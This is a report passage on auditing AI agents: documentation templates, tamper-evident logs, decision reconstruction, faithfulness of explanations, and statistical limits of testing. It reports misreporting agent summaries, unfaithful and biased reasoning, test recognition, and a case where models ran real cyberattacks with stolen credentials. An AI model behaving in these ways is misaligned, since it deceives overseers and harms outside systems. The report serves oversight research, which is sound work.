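The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary templates for public documents about AI datasets and models. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) divides the model template into eight fields: identification, intended use, usage rights, design, training, evaluation, maintenance and governance. Only identification is compulsory, so a provider could follow the basic template with a document that does little more than identify the model. A more detailed version recommends evaluation results, monitoring methods and, for models already in use, incident reports, but still leaves the change log optional.

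The draft deliberately omits whole AI systems because the agency considers documentation practices for them less mature. It therefore has no fields for an agent's instructions, tools, approval steps or signing limit. Two purchasing agents built on the same model could have identical, complete documents even if only one had a check in the software around the model. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, criticised this omission in an earlier version, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact (CADE, *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*). The agency accepted comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, and the next revision may be final (NIST describes the process on its website).

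### The Auditability Card

Nian and colleagues propose a short form that does cover the whole agent. Their Auditability Card has six questions, which the company might answer as follows for the purchasing agent:

1. **Which actions does the system record?** Offers, emails and signatures, with the supplier, price and payment term.
2. **Which phases of the work do the records cover?** Successful and refused signatures, but not retries after a failed email.
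3. **Which policies can software check from the records?** The signing limit and payment terms, but not whether the agent's messages were honest.
4. **How far can the records trace responsibility?** To the buyer who set the goal, but not to whoever last edited the instructions.
5. **What protects the records from alteration?** Only the procurement department's passwords.
6. **What happens if logs are missing?** The e-signature service still has the contracts, but the negotiations are lost.

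These are mediocre answers, but they would show an auditor where to look. Nian and colleagues value the card mainly because it forces companies to disclose such weaknesses. They fill one in for Aegis, their own software for checking an agent's tool calls before they run, and acknowledge that Aegis traces delegation only partly and cannot recover missing logs. They also suggest that the software used to build agents could generate part of the card automatically.

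The card does not set a pass mark, and Nian and colleagues have not yet used their framework to carry out a complete audit of a deployed agent. An auditor still has to check the answers. For example, a company that claims to record refused signatures should be able to produce the record of the refused attempt to sign for €126,000 of scanners.

### Paperwork that nobody checks

Staff often write these documents to get a project approved, then change the agent without updating them. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that thorough documentation is harder to keep current and can strain an organisation's resources. Outdated documents may do harm, because the board or an auditor might rely on them.

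Part of the solution is to write less. The company can leave out a page of principles about responsible AI, because it gives an auditor nothing to test. Software can produce some of the rest. The harness could export its tool list, permissions and model version every night and add any changes to the change history, even if an engineer forgot to record them. The company could also program the harness to reject any instructions missing from the register of approved versions, so that the agent would not start if an engineer had skipped the paperwork.

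People still have to document an agent's purpose, its known failures and the reasons for each change. Amironesei and Dunietz recommend documenting continuously and sharing the work among several people, since no single employee knows enough to write everything. For datasets, they also suggest recording who last checked the document's accuracy and when. That record would be just as useful for agents.

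The auditor can then check the documents against the agent. In a test environment, the auditor could ask the purchasing agent to use a tool not on its list. The auditor could also take ten contracts from the past year and compare the model version in each log with the change history. That history should also include the nine days in March when an engineer switched off the harness check. If they are missing, the auditor has good reason to doubt the history's other entries.

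## Can a single decision be reconstructed afterwards?

An auditor judging a single decision needs both documents about how the company set up the agent and records of what the agent did that day. Good records can establish what the agent signed, when, and with whose approval, but they are much weaker evidence of why the model chose to sign.

Suppose that on 9 June 2026 the purchasing agent signed a €58,000 contract for stretch film, with payment due after 45 days. Version 7 of the purchasing policy required a buyer to approve the supplier, price and payment term first. When the auditor arrives in December, the agent's log contains an approval, but the buyer says she approved a price of €54,000.

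### Five things to establish about one contract

The framework of Nian and colleagues has five dimensions, each a question the auditor must answer about the contract: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the records can be trusted. A system can fail on any one dimension while doing well on the other four.

Action recoverability requires the log to contain an entry for the signature, with enough detail to reconstruct what happened. Nian and colleagues measure whether the entry exists separately from whether it is detailed enough, because an entry that reads "signing tool called, 9 June, 15:20" records the action but omits the amount, €58,000.

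Lifecycle coverage concerns whether the log records the steps surrounding an action. Suppose the harness refused the agent's first attempt to sign because no approval was attached. The agent then attached the buyer's approval for €54,000, and the harness accepted it without comparing the prices. If the log leaves out the refusal, the signature looks routine. Current tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs between agents as distinct phases. When a log shows no refusal, an auditor also can't tell whether none occurred or the harness failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as unsolved.

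Policy checkability is whether the records are enough to show if the agent followed a rule. The framework covers only rules that software could check, such as "a buyer approves before the agent signs", so it excludes rules like "the agent must not mislead suppliers".

To establish who is responsible for the contract, the auditor has to trace it back through any agents and tools involved to the buyer who set the goal. If the purchasing agent had handed the negotiation to a separate pricing agent, the log might show only that the pricing agent accepted €58,000, not who had asked it to negotiate.

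The other four dimensions depend on evidence integrity. If the procurement department can edit the log, someone could have added the approval in November.

### One missing field

Checking a rule against a log can show that the agent complied, show that it violated the rule, or leave the question undecided. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable from that log, no matter how many events the log records.

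Suppose the log records who approved each contract and at what price, but not when. The buyer complied with the policy if she approved the stretch film at 14:02, but not if she approved it at 18:00, after the agent had signed. The log entry would be the same in both cases, so the auditor cannot tell whether she complied, however many entries without times the log contains. The same problem affects every other contract that needed approval and every other rule that depends on the time, such as one under which approvals expire after seven days.

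Before the agent starts work, the company can list the fields that each rule in its policy requires and check whether a sample log entry contains them. Adding a missing field later does not restore the data for earlier decisions, although another system, such as the finance department's approval system, may still hold it.

### Four levels of log protection

Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log from 0 to 3. The right-hand column gives a weakness that remains at each level.

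| Level | Protection | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | No means of detecting changes | Anyone with write access can alter the log unnoticed |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries | No cryptographic link protects the content of each entry |
| 2: hash-chained | Each entry includes a hash of the one before, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, so an edit breaks the chain | Whoever controls the log may be able to recalculate the whole chain |
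| 3: signed | A digital signature lets outsiders verify entries without relying on the original system | Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false entry |

The purchasing agent's log is at level 0 because only the procurement department's passwords protect it. To guard against someone recalculating a hash chain, the company can regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. An auditor can later check that the chain still contains that hash.

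### What the framework's measurements show

Nian and colleagues support their argument with measurements from three of their own tools.

A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical. About 64% of the weaknesses involved tools that accept the model's output without checking it. This is good evidence that public agent code often lacks basic safeguards, and a log written by insecure software deserves less trust. But only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. The scan also did not cover commercial products or test whether a decision could be reconstructed.

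The second tool, Aegis, writes a signed, hash-chained record of each tool call it checks. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls took at most 23.1 milliseconds longer. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason for a provider to refuse detailed logs. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, but these were selected examples. The test did not establish whether an agent in a real company could act without going through Aegis.

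The third tool is for cases where the logs are missing. It slightly alters a model's word choices in a pattern that someone with the key can later detect and use to estimate which agent wrote each part of a text. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 21% to 24%, compared with at most about 4% for the alternatives. The method might identify which agent wrote the email accepting €58,000, but not what the buyer approved. It works only if someone built the pattern into the agents beforehand.

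### An unaltered log can be incomplete

A signature can show that nobody has changed an entry, but not that the log contains every entry it should. Financial auditors similarly distinguish occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded).

Zhao proves the point by comparing two possible histories. In one, the purchasing agent signs two large contracts in June, both with approval. In the other, it also signs a third without approval, and the harness leaves that contract out of the log. Both histories produce the same log, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict on both. Saying that every contract had approval, or that one lacked it, would be wrong in one of the histories, so the auditor can only conclude that the log is not enough to decide. Signing the log does not help, because the third contract was never in it.

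The proof assumes that the agent and its team may omit actions from their log but never invent them. It also assumes that independent records are accurate. An independent record is one written by a system that the agent and its operating team do not control. Under these assumptions, an auditor can confirm a claim about every action only if three conditions hold:

1. **Coverage.** Independent evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. For contracts, the e-signature service could provide it if the agent has no other way to sign.
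2. **Authorization.** An independent record must show that a person approved the specific details the policy covers. An entry that says only "approved" would not settle whether the buyer accepted €54,000 or €58,000.
3. **Completeness as well as integrity.** The auditor must test whether anything is missing, separately from whether anyone changed what is there.

Zhao gives each claim one of three verdicts. A claim is supported if the records cover every relevant action and each one complied. It is contradicted if the records establish one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record. One bad contract can therefore disprove a claim even if half the other records are missing.

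The third verdict also covers the case left open by the purchasing claim in the previous section. A missing approval shows that claim is false only if the finance department's approval records are complete for the period. If they are complete and contain only an approval for €54,000, while the e-signature service holds a contract for €58,000, the records contradict the claim about the quarter. If the finance department lost its June records, the claim might still be true.

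#### The email case

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with the email example from the previous section, in which an invented firm's agent sends documents. The firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before the agent sends anything outside the firm. The claim is that every external email sent with an attachment in March 2026 met this policy. The auditor has the agent's log, the authorization server's record of approvals, and the mail gateway's record of deliveries.

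| Evidence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it email any address | Claim undecidable | Settings do not record what the agent sent |
| All three logs agree on an email, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | This email complied | Three separately written records match |
| A user confirmed an email in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no approval | Claim contradicted, if the server's log is complete | The policy requires an approval from the server |
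| The agent's log names no approval for an email, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email | The approval may have existed |
| The agent's signed log lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email | A person may have used the same account |

Zhao would report the lost log as a failure of record-keeping and leave open whether the email was a violation. The fourth email is a good reason to give an agent its own account, so that nobody can confuse its messages with an employee's.

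### What a second record changes

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, measured what auditors can learn from a log that only the harness writes. They first had a language model examine the source code of sixteen agent frameworks. It found that only the harness wrote the log in all sixteen. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check, and the other three kept only an append-only log of their own. A second model from another company also found no framework with an independently checkable record.

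The experiments used five harnesses for coding agents and fourteen programming tasks. In one test, the researchers added a hash chain to a harness's log and made the harness falsify entries as it ran. In 14 runs it omitted a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model did not produce. All 28 logs passed the hash chain check. Harnesses can therefore invent entries as well as omit them, although Zhao's proof assumes that they do not invent any.

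Some logs were incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, 19 of its 28 logs in one set of runs had gaps. Overall, the researchers found only 33 misleading logs among 365 unaltered ones, nearly all of them from SWE-agent.

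Careful reading did not reliably reveal whether a log had been altered. The researchers made one change to a copy of each of 115 logs and asked readers whether each version had been altered. Of three language models, the one that best told the versions apart flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging by majority among three people per log, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. The same language models used the logs to identify the software fault the agent was working on in 74% to 91% of runs, so an auditor can understand a log well and still not know whether it is true.

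The researchers then kept a second record outside the harness. It contained everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the agent started, and every file it changed. Ordinary software compared this record with the log. Anything found only in the second record had been omitted from the log, and anything found only in the log had been invented or changed.

In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, though it found real gaps in 15 of SWE-agent's logs. In an earlier test, it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 original logs. That number fell to one when the researchers added exceptions they had written after seeing some of the logs.

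The second record has limits too. A language model that knew the rules could get a false entry past the software by repeating a genuine sentence from the log. All 35 such attempts succeeded until the researchers allowed each genuine sentence to count only once. In purchasing, someone might similarly copy a real approval from one contract to another.

A record of the messages to and from the model is also not enough if the harness gives the model false information. The researchers built a harness that reported failed software tests as passed. The false result appeared in both the log and the recorded messages, and only the separate record of the test process showed that the tests had failed. If a harness gave the purchasing agent a figure of €47,000 when the supplier had quoted €44,000, the auditor would need the supplier's original email to find the error.

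Whoever keeps the second record could also falsify it. Dai and colleagues checked theirs against the model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and all matched.

These were programming tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to a three-week negotiation. But a purchasing agent is easier to audit than a coding agent in one respect, because other systems already record its most important actions. The e-signature service has the contracts, the mail server has the messages, and the finance department has the approvals. A hiring agent's rejections also pass through a mail server. The company mainly has to keep these records out of the operating team's control, make sure the agent cannot bypass the systems that write them, and give each action a common reference number so that an auditor can match the entries.

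### The agent's report of its own work

Managers often read only the summary that the agent writes when it finishes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such summaries with the logged actions in 5,851 real sessions with coding agents. On average, a summary referred to about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log. Summaries covered no more of the work in sessions where a person later had to correct the agent.

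Summaries are supposed to leave things out, so omissions alone are not faults. A more worrying result is that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its summary resembled the plan rather than its actions. If the purchasing agent planned to collect three quotes but collected one, a manager should not rely on the summary to reveal it. The researchers could not say how often the summaries were false, because the model they used to check them agreed with a human on only 55 of 99 claims.

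### Why did the agent reject this applicant?

Suppose the hiring agent gives an applicant 5.4, below the pass mark of 6, and writes that she has "limited experience with inventory systems". An auditor can check whether her CV supports that statement. Even if it does, the statement may not be the reason she scored 5.4. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the decision.

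*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that there is little reason to expect a model to explain its decisions faithfully. The model produces an explanation by the same process as the decision, without access to information about how it reached that decision. Asking for an explanation can also change the decision, and the model may write what is likely to please the reader.

Researchers often test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test with twelve open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The differences depended more on model family and training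 method than on size, so an auditor cannot assume that a larger model's reasoning is more faithful.

These rates are imprecise, because three ways of classifying the same answers gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found that about 87.5% of the models' working notes acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of their final answers. A company that keeps only the final explanation may therefore lose the more informative text.

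The results for hiring are no more reassuring than those for multiple-choice questions. In experiments by Karvonen and Marks, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned either.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for such unstated influences. The software uses a language model to guess which traits might matter, then creates two versions of each application that differ in one trait. It reports a trait if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites the trait in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Five of the seven models tested had an unstated preference for women, and five favoured applicants whose names or other details suggested they were Black. Most of the effects were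 three to five percentage points.

The method is limited because a language model wrote the paired versions, some of which may have differed in more than the intended trait, and because the hiring test covered only a software engineering job. But it shows how a model can justify opposite decisions equally well. In a test on loans, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of an application that differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, citing the applicant's debts, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts.

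Stated reasons still contain some information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's decision on a similar case. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If observers predict 80% of decisions correctly without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30% fewer errors. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those written by other models that had made the same decision, which is evidence that models have some access to how they decide.

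However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers, all of them language models, made the wrong prediction. An auditor looking at one rejected applicant cannot tell from the text whether the explanation for her rejection is one of these, so the stated reason needs checking. The auditor could test it by adding two years of experience with inventory systems to a copy of her CV and running both versions several times. If the scores stay at about 5.4, the stated reason probably did not decide the outcome. This test works only if the company kept the CV, instructions and job description, and the provider still offers the same model version.

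Reasons are much easier to verify when ordinary code enforces them. If the software rejects everyone without a forklift licence, an auditor can read the rule and check the application. If a model writes an explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached its decision, an employer in the European Union that simply forwards it may not be giving the rejected applicant the explanation she is entitled to.

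### The privacy cost of full logs

A complete log of the hiring agent would contain every CV, every message, and perhaps requests for disability adjustments. It could also contain things that applicants never disclosed. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast speculated about applicants' race in its reasoning. For example, it inferred from the name Shanice that one applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority. An employer that stores such reasoning is keeping guesses about people's ethnicity, even if they had no effect on the decision.

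Keeping a second record to check the logs adds to the problem. In Dai and colleagues' tests, this record needed to be about 1.08 times the size of the logs, and the version the researchers stored was 2.78 times their size. For a hiring agent, that could mean at least one more copy of every application that someone could steal or misuse.

EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with this principle but do not establish which privacy measures would leave the records good enough for an audit. Zhao recommends that the second record contain only the fields needed to decide the claim, with limits on who can read it and how long the company keeps it.

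To check that the hiring agent applied its pass mark correctly, an auditor might need only an application number, the score, the pass mark, the decision and the time in the second record. The record could also include a hash of the CV, so that the auditor could confirm which version the agent received. The hash may still count as personal data, because the company can link it to the applicant. The CV itself would stay in the recruitment system rather than the log, so the company can delete it on schedule without breaking the log's chain of hashes.

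Whenever the company leaves a field out of its records, an auditor can no longer tell whether some rules were followed. Without the CV, an auditor can confirm that the software correctly rejected a score of 5.4, but not that the applicant deserved 5.4. The company could keep full records for a random sample of applications and minimal ones for the rest. An auditor could then estimate how often the agent misreads CVs, but could not fully reconstruct the decision about an applicant outside the sample who complains a year later.

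## Why is testing an agent's behaviour from outside not enough?

Records can show what an agent has done. To find out what it would do in other situations, an auditor usually gives it test cases and examines its answers. An audit in which the auditor can only run such tests is called a black-box audit. These tests measure some things well, but they cannot rule out rare failures, and their results may not hold after the agent changes.

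### The argument against relying on black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) bases its case on five premises. This report adds the examples from purchasing.

1. **Nobody can test every input.** Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so they miss failures that typical tests do not trigger. One example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular signal.
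2. **Auditors cannot examine the parts separately.** If the purchasing agent does not sign a contract for €60,000, a tester cannot tell whether the model declined or the harness blocked it.
3. **The results can mislead.** They depend on which questions the auditor asks. A system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way, and a developer who knows the test cases can change the answers to them without correcting the flaw.
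4. **Explanations obtained from outside are unreliable.** This includes the reasons a model gives for its own decisions.
5. **The results offer little help with repairs.** A developer can train the model on the cases it failed, but this may leave the underlying cause in place.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors can scrutinise a model much more thoroughly with access to its internals and development records than with queries alone. They also conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because readers cannot interpret the results otherwise. These conclusions are more modest than the paper's title, "Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", and leave room for black-box tests as part of an audit.

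Cathy O'Neil, who runs an algorithm-auditing company, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). She wrote that all five points were wrong, although she accepted that three were true and only denied that they matter. In her view, an auditor should decide whether an algorithm harms people and leave engineers to find and repair the faulty part. She argued that an auditor who did both might look only for fixable problems. She called explanations of algorithms "almost always nonsense" and would rather measure the harm.

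O'Neil rejected the other two points outright. Her audits use all the historical data she can get, so she sees how a system treated real people and does not have to guess which inputs matter. If a system consistently passes a well-designed set of discrimination tests, she does not mind how it reasons.

The two sides are mostly concerned with different failures. O'Neil looks for harms that appear in large numbers of past decisions, while Casper and colleagues also want to find failures that have not happened yet. O'Neil gets her historical data from the companies she audits, sometimes because a regulator insists. Someone who can only query a hiring agent does not have those data, so O'Neil's method needs more than black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, though it does not need the model's internals.

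| Audit question | Are outputs enough? |
|---|---|
| Did the hiring agent interview men and women at different rates last year? | Yes, with complete records for each position |
| Did the purchasing agent sign anything above €50,000 last year? | Yes, with the e-signature service's records |
| Could an unusual message get the purchasing agent to reveal its price limit? | One disclosure proves that it could, but a clean test does not prove that it could not |
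| Did the model or the harness refuse to sign? | No |
| Why did the hiring agent reject this applicant? | Only partly, because changing her CV can show whether a stated reason mattered but not how the model decided |
| Will the agent behave the same way next year? | No |

O'Neil is right about selection rates and other harms that an auditor can count, while Casper and colleagues are right about rare failures, causes and future behaviour. O'Neil does not regard audits as a guarantee either. A 2026 episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, by Frazier and O'Neil, covers how an audit can create a false sense of security.

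### What 300 clean tests prove

An auditor runs 300 test negotiations, and the purchasing agent handles every one correctly. This does not prove that its failure rate is zero. If the agent fails in a share p of negotiations and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the auditor can rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that remains possible follows from:

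(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

An agent that passes 300 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If it conducts 20,000 negotiations a year, the test results are consistent with anywhere from zero to about 200 failures.

Testing is much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. To show that the agent reveals its price limit in fewer than 5% of negotiations, 60 tests without a failure are enough. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such tests, which is more than the agent's real negotiations in a year. Even then, the agent could still reveal its limit about twice a year.

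A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. For 300 tests that is 1.6%, or about 320 failures a year. If engineers then correct the fault and the agent passes the same 300 cases, the auditor still needs new cases before going back to 3/n, because the engineers may have fixed only the case that failed. Running 30 cases ten times each does not count as 300 independent tests, since an agent that handles a case once will probably handle it again.

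A company might accept 200 possible failures if each is a clumsy email, but not if each is a contract with a fraudulent supplier. For the most serious failures, a limit in the harness is better evidence than any practical number of tests, because an auditor can read the code that enforces it.

### Tests that do not resemble real negotiations

The 3/n bound holds only if the test cases are a random sample of the work the agent will do. If all 300 test suppliers quoted in euros, but 4% of real suppliers quoted in pounds and the agent misread half of those quotes, it would fail in 2% of real negotiations, or 400 a year. That is twice the 1% maximum given by the bound, and more tests in euros would not reveal the problem.

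The mix of test cases can matter more than their number. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) tested 13 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, on 97 tasks from industrial quality control. At certain points the agent had to check whether its data were good enough for the next analysis, for example whether a gauge measured precisely enough. The researchers prepared versions of the same task that differed only in the data, so that continuing was right in one and wrong in another.

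On average, the models made the right choice 92% of the time when they should have continued and 19% of the time when they should not have. They often reported the result of the check correctly, then ran the analysis that result ruled out. This measure is strict, because a forbidden calculation counts as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts who read a sample of reports from 11 of the agents estimated that, when the agent should not have continued, 47% of reports relied on invalid evidence, with a margin from 31% to 61%.

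These models would average about 88% on a test set with 95 cases where the agent should continue and five where it should stop, but about 56% on one with 50 of each. An auditor of the purchasing agent should therefore report separately on the negotiations the agent should have abandoned, such as one with a supplier that the company register lists as dissolved.

Telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped some of them. One model's correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% in cases where it should have stopped, but fell from 82% to 67% in cases where it should have continued. The other 12 models still made the right choice less than half the time when they should have stopped.

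Test cases drawn at random from last year's negotiations give the best estimate of how the agent behaves in ordinary work. The auditor can add difficult cases but should count them separately, because they do not represent the usual mix. Neither group will include a kind of supplier or fraud that first appears next year.

### The same task with different results

An agent can pass a test in one run and fail it in the next. Researchers therefore measure both the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in several runs and the share it completes in every run. The second measure is more relevant for an agent that signs contracts without review.

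*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports results from repeated runs of ordinary computer tasks. An agent running GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 70% of tasks in an average run and 61% in all three runs. If every task had the same 70% chance of success, the agent would have completed only about 34% of them in all three. Its failures were therefore concentrated in certain tasks, and repeated runs can help an auditor find them.

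Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' choice of words made two smaller models more consistent and a third model less consistent. Spelling out what counted as success worked better, raising the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three runs from 45% to 58%. A company can clarify its own agent's instructions in the same way.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times, and the tasks included customer-service work such as issuing refunds. The paper scores an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times out of five.

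Consistency remained low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over the period, even though accuracy rose. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Suppliers phrase the same offer in many ways, so an auditor should test several wordings. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The study covered only two sets of tasks and one harness for each, so a particular company's agent could be more or less consistent than the ones tested.

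Published scores too often come from a single run, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026). If the purchasing agent handles a certain renewal correctly 80% of the time, a single test has an 80% chance of missing the problem. The auditor would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately. A company that sets the minimums afterwards can choose ones that its agent has already met.

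### When the agent changes after the test

A test result applies only to the version the auditor tested. After a change to the model, instructions or tools, the agent may behave differently, so the auditor can no longer use 300 earlier clean tests to put an upper limit on its failure rate. The company may never learn of changes the provider makes.

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A purchasing agent built on that model might have conceded more to suppliers that week, and the company using the agent would have found nothing in its own change history to explain it.

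Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) use this episode to argue, in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, that many audits apply to a model's name and not to an identifiable system. For two months, they repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names and recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each answer to identify the configuration behind it. Across 69,600 answers, every name returned at least 37 different codes, and no code accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. Four of the names included a date, which customers generally take to mean a fixed version. However, OpenAI does not explain precisely what the codes mean, so a new code does not prove that the model's behaviour changed.

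Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, looked for changes in the output itself. They sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities each model assigned to various next words. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected undisclosed changes, or roughly one per service every 14 months. None occurred in the 19 OpenAI services. Together with Ristea and Mavroudis's results, this suggests that many of OpenAI's configuration changes have little effect on the output, although the two studies cover different periods.

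The one-letter test costs about $0.14 a year for a model such as GPT-4.1, so any company can afford it. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities the test requires. The test also doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters for contracts. It works best as an alarm that prompts the auditor to repeat the more expensive tests.

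A provider or reseller could also replace the advertised model with a cheaper one. If the original model's weights are public, an auditor can run an authentic copy and compare its answers with those of the service, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. An auditor cannot do this when the developer keeps the weights private. For such models, *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026), a study of resellers, compares the accuracy of a reseller's answers with that of the official service. This can show that the reseller's answers are worse, but not which model produced them.

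A swap is harder to detect if only some requests go to the cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also alter a model's output by adjusting settings, so a difference alone is not evidence of a swap. The paper's test looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings, and it detected low rates of substitution with few queries. Ristea and Mavroudis cite other researchers who found software tests unreliable against subtle substitutions.

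A stronger solution would be for the provider's hardware to sign each answer together with the exact configuration that produced it. This needs cooperation from the provider and equipment that does not yet exist at commercial scale. Until it does, an auditor depends on the provider's notices of changes and on repeating the tests regularly.

### Mistaking a test for real use, and real use for a test

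A model may behave differently in a test because it recognises the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

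The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked. It did not measure whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and real ones in all six models it examined. This is also evidence that models can distinguish the two, but it does not show that they behave differently.

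If a model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the test could overstate or understate how well it follows the rules in real use. The model might follow them more carefully because someone is checking, or less carefully because nothing real is at stake. An auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell which happened. Invented suppliers with round prices and no history could reveal that a negotiation is a test, so past negotiations with the names changed are probably better test material.

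The opposite mistake has also occurred. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were asked to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer and told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as a simulation. An internal research model decided that it was working in a replica of the entire internet, and stopped its attack when it realised that this was false. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that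 the company was part of the exercise.

In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its statements about a simulation are therefore weak evidence of why it acted.

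Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. None of its cybersecurity exercises had combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that could not be solved by permitted means. When Anthropic later simulated such a situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they described the environment as fake, and in the simulation they were right. The simulation therefore cannot show how often they would mistake real systems for fake ones.

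Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, and nobody instructs a purchasing agent to attack anything. The incidents are still relevant to purchasing because an agent that mistook a real supplier for a fictional one might sign a contract carelessly. A test with only fictional suppliers could not reveal this mistake, because the agent would be right to think they were fictional.

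### If the audited party adapts its answers

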